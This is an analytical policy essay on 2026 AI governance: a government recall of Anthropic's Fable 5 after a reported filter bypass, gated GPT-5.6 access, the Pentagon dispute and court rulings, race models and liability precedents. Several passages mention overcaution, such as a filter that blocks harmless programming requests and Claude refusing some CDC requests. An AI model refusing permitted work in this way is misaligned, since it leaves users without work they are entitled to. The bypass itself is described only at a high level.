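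The industry's common position is now that defenders should have the strongest models. In late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, called on AI developers to provide their best models to organisations such as hospitals. Several of the signatories would be selling those models. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reported that the companies also wanted governments to help pay for cyberdefence.

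### What 19 days offline cost

Economists could study Italy's ban on ChatGPT by comparing Italy with France and Austria, where people kept their access. The June shutdown affected every country on the same day, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so there is much less evidence about its effects.

The best figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to models from many companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated each vendor's weekly share of the traffic. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. Three rows in the table combine the analysis's figures for separate vendors.

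| Share of OpenRouter traffic, June 2026 | 2–8 June (before release) | 9–15 June (release and shutdown) | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google together | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Other Chinese vendors | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All Chinese vendors | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

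The table does not support the conclusion in *Quantitative Analysis* that Z.ai took Anthropic's lost share. The Chinese vendors' combined share barely moved, so Z.ai seems to have gained mostly from other Chinese companies. Anthropic's share fell about three points from its peak, but total traffic was growing fast, and at the end of June Anthropic was still handling about a fifth more traffic than in the week before Fable 5 came out. Most of its customers evidently went on using other Claude models.

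The timing of a rival's launch also makes the shutdown's effect harder to isolate. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited it as evidence that customers could not rely on American models, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Z.ai's shares rose 33 per cent. But GLM-5.2 was also free to download and about a tenth of the price of Fable 5, so it would have attracted developers anyway. OpenRouter's users are also unusually willing to switch models, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a bank with a long contract would do.

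American models had been losing share on OpenRouter well before June. Their share of traffic fell from about 70 per cent to about 30 per cent in the year to August, which Fortune (2026) attributes to price and performance. By the first week of June, before the order, Chinese models had two-thirds of the traffic.

Nobody has measured how much work was lost in the shutdown. Stamos thought that few companies could have come to depend on a model that had been out for three days, but that pulling the older Opus 4.8 would have brought down systems all over the world. Anthropic's revenue shows no lasting damage. It grew 45 per cent in the third quarter to $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. His explanations for why growth was slower than before are rival models, disappointing versions of Opus, the 30-day storage of customers' requests and the season, not the shutdown.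 Anthropic listed the shutdown among the risks in its prospectus and warned investors that it could happen again.

The political reaction abroad was stronger. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said others can unplug infrastructure they control. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. The EU asked for guaranteed access to Mythos for cyberdefence, and India used the episode to press ahead with its own AI plans. So far these are mostly statements, and they are hard to separate from an older wish for independence from American technology. If they lead governments to spend heavily on weaker domestic models, the loss will be far greater than from 19 days without Fable 5.

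Some of the disruption continued after the model returned. Anthropic says the new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Since Anthropic relaxed its rules in September, it has permitted most of what alarmed officials in June.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes, the strongest called Sol. At the government's request, it offered them only to a small group of partners. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that there were about 20 and that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the users, companies and defenders who need them. Its chief executive,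 Sam Altman, accepted the testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," TechCentral reported.

CAISI evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The public release began on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement, once the administration had approved it. Quartz (2026) notes that this went beyond the voluntary scheme in the June order.

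Thirteen days was a short time to wait for an outside test of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI described as competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking skill. The delay also did less damage than a recall of the same length would have, because nobody had yet built anything on the model.

Altman's objection is still sound. Officials can find out whether a model is dangerous by testing it, but choosing its customers lets them favour some companies over others. The government had published no criteria for choosing customers, and OpenAI did not name the ones chosen. Quartz also reports that Altman was still discussing a possible government stake in OpenAI. A government that might own part of one developer should not decide, customer by customer, who can buy from that developer or its rivals.

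### How the order changes developers' incentives

Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases. No developer knows how to make a filter that nobody can bypass, so if any bypass led to a recall, every developer that uses filters would eventually face one.

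Recalling a model whenever someone gets past one of its blocks would also hit the most careful developers first. Fable 5's filter has a wide safety margin that covers requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic thinks the reported bypass reached only into that margin. Stamos says GPT-5.5 has no such filter and would have done what was asked, so there would have been no bypass to report. Suppose one developer blocks ten kinds of request, only two of them dangerous, and another blocks just those two. If outsiders have a 5 per cent chance each year of finding a way past any one block, the first developer faces about a 40 per cent chance of a recall and the second about 10 per cent. The first developer's model is no more dangerous, and the easiest way for that developer to reduce its risk of a recall is to remove the eight blocks on requests that aren't dangerous.

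A developer could also make its model worse at security work. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, security leaders said they feared companies would remove abilities that defenders use. Anthropic's stricter filter had a similar effect for a few months.

Such a rule also encourages testing, but not all of it would be useful. A company that finds a bypass can get a competitor's best product taken off the market by telling the government before telling the developer. There is no evidence that Amazon acted for that reason. As a major investor it stood to lose from the shutdown, and it has legitimate reasons to test models it hosts. But a company with worse motives could report a bypass to hurt a competitor. Developers would have less reason to search hard for flaws or share what they find. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, warned that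 the order could discourage them from being open with the government.

The administration would answer that it never applied such a rule. Someone familiar with its thinking told POLITICO that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Punishing a dismissive response is much better policy than punishing a flaw, because any developer can avoid the penalty by acting promptly. But a company can respond properly only if it knows the problem and the deadline, and Anthropic says it had 90 minutes and no details.

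Under this pressure, Anthropic trained a new filter within three weeks, promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and began work on a common way of judging bypasses. As in Italy, cutting off access got a company to act quickly. A worldwide shutdown was probably not needed to get these results, though, since Anthropic could have trained the filter while Fable 5 was running.

### A published standard and a deadline

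Stamos compared the order with the grounding of an aircraft. When American regulators ground a Boeing, the company knows which rule it has broken and what it must do to get the plane flying again, but Anthropic knew neither. Italy's data protection authority eventually gave OpenAI that clarity by setting nine conditions, with a deadline for each.

The scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others could supply part of the missing standard. It would score a bypass on four questions:

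- Capability gain: how far does it take the user beyond tools that are already available?
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- Ease of weaponisation: how much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can other people get hold of the technique?

The first question is effectively about marginal risk. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on this question and on breadth. It might score higher on the other two, since Anthropic called the technique relatively simple. The proposal does not yet include a method for combining the scores. Multiplying them would make sense, because an easy and well-known technique does no extra harm if it yields nothing new.

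A scale still needs deadlines. A regulator might require withdrawal within hours for a broad bypass that gives attackers real help, a repair within 30 days for a narrow one, and only a record for one that adds nothing to existing tools. Under rules like these, Fable 5 would have stayed online in June while Anthropic fixed the filter. The scale's weakness is that the companies it would judge are writing it, so CAISI or another independent body should do the scoring.

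The 30-day federal review lets officials examine a model before anyone depends on it, which is the right time. But the threshold is classified, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered. The review is also only nominally voluntary, since Kessler told the House that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they do not take part. Cooperating does not protect a company either. People close to Anthropic say that the government tested Fable 5 before its release and did not object, yet it ordered the recall three days later. The review would be more useful to developers if, once a model had passed, the government could reverse its decision only on new evidence that it had shown to the company.

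Amodei wants Congress to replace these arrangements with a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside the leading developers. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The waiting period is meant to keep AI systems from improving each other faster than people can check them, a danger unrelated to the June order.

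Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape rules that protect them from competition. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, in the newsletter The Batch, raised the same fear about any government control of releases, and disclosed that the newsletter's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. The fear is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford a team of resident evaluators more easily than a company trying to catch up with it. But Sacks had defended the June order, under which one department could stop a product by private letter. A law with public tests would give officials much less room to favor particular companies.

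Mowshowitz has a different criticism, based on Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic will accept resident evaluators on its own, but it will adopt the rest of the plan only if the whole industry does. There is a fair argument for this condition, since a developer that waited alone would lose customers to its rivals, and the dangerous work would go on elsewhere. But according to Mowshowitz, the prospectus makes using AI to build better AI the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company will lose to its rivals without it. Until Congress acts, Anthropic therefore has a strong commercial reason to keep doing what its chief executive wants the law to slow down.

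## The Pentagon's penalty on Anthropic for keeping limits on Claude

The US government penalised Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Four months later, the government recalled Fable 5 because of a gap in the model's safeguards.

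### The ultimatum

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had already loosened its usual terms to let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The limits on surveillance and weapons existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and could not change the model or switch it off once the Pentagon had it.

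In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to drop those two. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published a day before the deadline. He pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

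Trump announced his ban 73 minutes before the deadline, allowing the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth issued a much wider order barring any company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Under that order, a caterer with an army contract could not have used Claude for its accounts. The formal letter, dated 3 March, was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter covered only their work on Pentagon contracts, and offered to supply the military at nominal cost while it changed suppliers.

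### Who should decide

The Pentagon's argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on weapons or surveillance, but voters cannot remove the head of a software company. If every supplier could rule out lawful uses it disliked, the limits on American forces would depend on who had won the contract. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump policy group, Thayer (2026) makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military cannot count on a vital tool if its maker reserves control over lawful uses.

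Officials gave examples. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission each time it needed an exception. In 2025 Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

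Amodei agrees that the military, not a company, makes military decisions. But he thinks today's models are too unreliable to select targets by themselves, and says the Pentagon did not accept his offer to help improve them. He also complains that surveillance law has fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

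Amodei's case on weapons is stronger than his case on data, because reliability is a technical question and a manufacturer usually knows its product's faults best. Whether the government may buy and combine Americans' data is a political question that Congress should settle. Even so, a company doesn't have to sell its product for every lawful use, and Thayer accepts that it may decline the government's business. Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, notes that Anthropic was willing to continue under the existing contract or to let the Pentagon end it. Democratic accountability is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, but not to punish Anthropic as well.

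### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code, which dates from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and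 Hegseth had announced the penalties. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and in April officials were discussing how to use Mythos Preview. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against agencies that had taken only interim steps.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the Pentagon's order while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the order by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse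 certain tasks, and that the company's motives are irrelevant, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive because it comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the law.

Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider measures, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably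 agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

The courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin pointed out that the limits had been in place for two years without complaint, and that the penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The D.C. Circuit answered that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Amodei's advocacy and kept negotiating, so the cause must have been the contract dispute. That dispute explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from using it for any purpose. On that point, Lin's account is more convincing.

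The D.C. Circuit's reading could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. The National Law Review warns that it might cover any company that can update its software or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. It could also cover every AI developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests. The Pentagon can't exclude them all, so it would have wide discretion over whom to penalise, and developers would have a reason to avoid disagreeing with it publicly.

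### The rival that signed

On 27 February, the day of Trump's ban, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses.

| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI signed |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No deliberate tracking, including with purchased data (added 2 March) |
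| Autonomous weapons | None without human control, for now | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | The contract | The contract, OpenAI's own filters and its security-cleared staff |

OpenAI says its agreement has more safeguards than Anthropic's original contract. Its enforcement is stronger, since OpenAI runs the model on cloud servers and can update the filters itself, whereas Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to keep its word. But the wording on weapons is weaker, because it leaves the decision about human control to existing rules. OpenAI responds that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, and the contract covers only the cloud. This is a practical barrier, though a weapon with a reliable data link might be able to use the model in the cloud.

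The Pentagon had objected to a supplier having a veto, yet OpenAI's filters can block a request, which Anthropic's contract terms could not do. The Pentagon may have treated the two companies differently because OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as a principle. Michael's personal dealings with Anthropic or the public quarrel may also have mattered.

The Pentagon got a model from OpenAI despite Anthropic's refusal, but the refusal probably improved the terms. OpenAI added the surveillance clause three days after the deal, during a backlash from users. It also told the government not to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and asked that every developer be offered the same terms.

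### What Anthropic lost and gained

Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had stopped using Claude. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. One Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, many of them afraid of the consequences of associating with it.

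Anthropic told the California court that if the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue. This was a litigant's forecast, and Lin's injunction prevented much of the damage after a month. Hegseth's threat to Anthropic's other customers was far more dangerous to the company than losing the Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $25 million a quarter, about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

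Consumers, by contrast, pushed the Claude app to first place in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. The Decoder attributes the rise to users rallying behind Anthropic. The timing makes this plausible, and the dispute probably caused most of the jump. But the ranking reflects recent downloads, not how many people kept using Claude or paid for it. Business customers, who had contracts to protect, were more worried than impressed.

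The dispute is a much weaker explanation for Anthropic's later success. The company's revenue grew rapidly in the third quarter, after it released its strongest models, and a burst of app downloads in the spring could not have caused that growth by itself. Better products are the more likely cause, especially among business customers. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the designation had harmed Anthropic's reputation, noting reports that the company's value had risen above $900 billion. But that rise does not show that the designation did no harm, because nobody knows what the company would have been worth without it. Lin answered a similar argument by saying that her injunction had held off the harm.

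A better test would compare Anthropic's sales to defence contractors with its sales to similar companies that have no military work, before and after February. If the contractors' spending grew more slowly, the gap would be a fair estimate of the business sales lost to the penalty.

### Why refusing alone is hard

Economists often use a payoff table to describe this kind of choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies, A and B, can each supply an AI system without limits. The contract is worth $100 million in profit, which they split if both sign. Misuse would cost each company $60 million through lost public trust in AI, whichever one supplied the system. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's, in millions of dollars.

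| | B refuses | B signs |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −60, +40 |
| **A signs** | +40, −60 | −10, −10 |

A and B each do better by signing, whatever the other does, so both sign and both lose $10 million. Neither would have lost anything if both had refused. A company that refuses alone still suffers the harm and also gives up the money.

Customers can make refusing the better choice for both companies by moving more than $50 million of profit from a company that signs alone to the one that refuses. A fine of more than $50 million on any company that signs would also work. If refusing brought a $200 million penalty, customers would have to move more than $250 million instead. The people who downloaded Claude in protest were rewarding refusal, while Hegseth's order was an attempt to penalize it.

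The table leaves out differences between the products. Hegseth himself said Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and the Pentagon gave itself six months to replace it. A company whose model is well ahead can delay a use by refusing it, and may be able to bargain for limits, but it loses this advantage as its rivals catch up.

### The race to build AI first

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a related problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams with different capabilities race to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

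A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The letter e stands for enmity. At 0 a team is equally happy for its rival to win, and at 1 it dislikes that as much as a disaster. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level will be

lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

where the lead is the gap between their capabilities. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

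Armstrong and his co-authors found that more enmity between teams increases the danger, and that adding teams can too. Surprisingly, they also found that information makes things worse. In one example, two teams are each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. If neither team knows either capability, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, it averages 67 per cent, because teams that learn they are nearly level cut their safety sharply.

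These results depend on the strong assumptions that the winner takes everything, safety always slows a team down, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and the teams cannot make binding agreements. The market for AI is less extreme. Several companies can sell to the same customers, some of whom pay for safety, and the Pentagon dispute was about the use of existing AI models, not a race to build a new one. The race model is more useful for decisions about training the most powerful systems, where developers do fear that a rival will get there first. Even there, its formula suggests that a developer with a large lead has room to be careful, and that reducing hostility between developers helps.

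### The legal obstacle to agreeing

Competitors could avoid both traps by agreeing to hold back together, but American antitrust law forbids them from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support amounted to an illegal agreement. Their complaint is that paying customers lose out if the products improve more slowly.

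Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could talk about safety, but Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

The subscribers will have to show that the companies coordinated, because chief executives who say similar things in public may not have agreed on anything. An actual pact to slow down would be harder to defend. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an American engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it led to unsafe work, rejecting the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

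*AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their position makes sense for exchanges of safety information. Regulators could say that developers may warn each other about a dangerous flaw but may not discuss prices or launch dates, whereas a broad exemption might protect both kinds of conversation. Guidance would do much less for a joint slowdown, because it cannot make an illegal agreement lawful, and private customers could still sue. The companies can lawfully ask Congress together for a rule that binds them all. Amodei took this route in November when he proposed legislation.

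## Liability: vaccines, medical implants and California's vetoed AI bill

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent injuries by making them pay for those their products cause. It doesn't require officials to decide in advance who may use a product, so people who dislike bans and licences often prefer it. But liability can also restrict access. If a company expects to pay more in damages than a product earns, it will withdraw the product, and customers will lose it just as they would under a ban.

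### How damages lead to care

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard analysis in the 1980s. A company spends an amount c on care. The chance of an accident, p(c), falls as this spending rises, and an accident does harm H. The total cost to society is

c + p(c) × H

and the best level of care makes this sum as small as possible. If courts make the company pay for all the harm, it faces the same sum, so the cheapest choice for the company is also the best one for everybody. A negligence rule, under which the company pays only if it took too little care, leads to the same level of care as long as courts can tell how much was enough.

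A judgment-proof company cannot pay for all the harm. If it has only W to lose, it minimises

c + p(c) × (H or W, whichever is smaller)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 to 1 per cent. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, so its benefit to society exceeds its cost. Under strict liability, a company with only $1 billion to lose would save $10 million in expected damages, so it would skip the precaution. Under a negligence rule it would save $20 million, because a careful company would owe nothing, but that is still less than the precaution costs. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $5 billion to lose under strict liability, or $2.5 billion under negligence.

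The richest AI developers, including Anthropic, easily pass that test. A start-up that modifies a free model might not, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. As a partial remedy, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters. If the precaution in the example also cut the chance of such a near miss from 20 to 10 per cent, damages of just over $400 million per near miss would make the precaution worthwhile, and the company could afford them. But a court would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that never happened.

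Damages can also be so high that a company withdraws a product that does more good than harm. Suppose a company earns $100 million from a product, expects to pay $150 million in damages, and gives other people $400 million in benefits that it cannot charge for. It withdraws the product to avoid losing $50 million, and society loses $350 million. This happens because the company pays for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit. If everyone who benefited were a customer, the company could raise its price to cover the $50 million. But vaccines also protect the neighbours of the people who get them.

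### Vaccine makers and the 1986 scheme

In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court described the effect of lawsuits on the American market for DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents filed nine suits against its makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the middle of the decade. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short, and federal health officials advised doctors to postpone some booster doses.

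Many of the suits blamed the vaccine for permanent brain damage, but later research found no good evidence for this. It did often cause fever, and sometimes seizures, and a gentler version replaced it in the 1990s. But the damages manufacturers feared were far out of proportion to the harm, so the withdrawals were not a sign that liability was working.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. An injured child's family applies to a federal fund and does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. A tax on each dose pays for the awards, which moves the cost of injuries from the manufacturer to everyone who gets the vaccine. A family can refuse the award and sue, but the Supreme Court has ruled that families cannot sue over a vaccine's design.

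The Act kept companies in the market and paid injured people faster, but it removed one reason to improve old vaccines. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in her *Bruesewitz* dissent that nobody would be left to make sure that manufacturers kept up with the science. Research continued, however. The economist Amy Finkelstein found that three policies favouring existing vaccines, including the 1986 fund, were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new ones. The other two policies raised demand for vaccines, so the figure does not measure the effect of liability protection alone.

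### Medical implants

Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, used a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. In the late 1980s surgeons noticed that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, so patients filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which could pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but that took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's polymer, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars.

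DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to deal with implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as the main reason.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect of this on invention. They sorted 46,645 patents on medical devices, filed from 1985 to 1995, into narrow technical categories, and compared categories made up mostly of implants with the rest. They left out jaw and breast implants because scandals over those products might have put inventors off directly. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, the average implant category had 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 the comparison predicted, a shortfall of 36 per cent. The gap appeared in 1990 and was about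 four times as wide by 1995.

Several checks support the explanation that inventors could not get materials. Foreign implant makers, who had easier access to foreign suppliers, cut their patenting less than American ones. FDA approvals of new implants fell too. Some companies may have moved their research from implants to other devices, but this accounts for at most 17 per cent of the effect. The decline affected firms of every size in fields without a scandal, so some careful inventors must have stopped.

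In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability unless they helped design or make the implant. Patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients at least $4.1 billion a year, though they do not subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused.

They suggest that AI could follow the same pattern, because a few large companies supply general-purpose models to many small ones, whose products could cause harms that are hard to predict. If a start-up's diagnostic chatbot injured patients and the start-up went bankrupt, the patients would sue the company that made the underlying model. That company might then ban medical uses, since they bring in a small part of its revenue. But copying the 1998 exemption would be a mistake. DuPont had no control over how Vitek shaped the polymer DuPont supplied, whereas a model's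 developer largely determines how the model behaves and can monitor its use and correct faults after the sale.

### When liability makes products better

The implant case is unusual. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s and found that companies with higher liability costs generally spent more on research. Average liability costs were associated with about 15 per cent more research relative to sales, and the relationship reversed only when liability costs were very high. Because the study compares companies at one time, the pattern may partly reflect inventive industries attracting more lawsuits. An earlier study by Galasso and Luo is less open to that objection. When some states limited doctors' liability for malpractice, patenting of medical devices fell there relative to other states, apparently because doctors had less reason to want safer equipment.

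Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a major group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same category. Other companies' applications in that category also fell, but by less. Neither effect spread to other categories, applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and patenting did not slow. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer, with fewer reports of death and injury.

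Taken with the implant study, this suggests that the size of the liability relative to the business matters most. Device makers sued over their own products had revenue to protect and kept inventing, whereas suppliers who risked millions for a few thousand dollars in sales had a strong reason to leave the market.

For two decades the FDA kept reports of problems with about 100 types of device in a database that the public could not see. The 2024 study also found that whether reports were public significantly affected the likelihood of lawsuits, presumably because lawyers search public reports for cases. So a company that reports faults openly may face more lawsuits, even if its products are no worse than its rivals', which gives it a reason to stay silent.

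### What SB 1047 would have done

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, which probably included no model then on sale. It also covered expensive modifications of those models. A developer would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan, and publish a version without sensitive details;
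- be able to shut down all the copies under its control;
- keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm";
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. The maximum fine would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first fine would have been at most $10 million, which is small compared with the harm. Damages and court orders were the more important threats. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care,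 a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan and how closely the developer had followed it.

Supporters said that the bill mostly asked developers to do what they had already promised. They also pointed out that ordinary negligence law already applied to AI, so a careful developer had little new to fear. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, as did Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic had asked for changes that would make the bill rely less on penalties imposed before any harm occurred. After the legislature made some of them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

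OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said the bill would hurt universities, small companies and open-source developers, who build on models that larger companies release.

The prediction that companies would leave California was weak because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its offices were. The evidence from devices also suggests that a company won't give up its main product over liability it can afford. The argument that liability would discourage open models was stronger. A company that gives a model away earns little from it directly while other people get most of the benefit, as in the second example, so even moderate liability could persuade it to stop. But mistakes with open models are also the hardest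 to correct.

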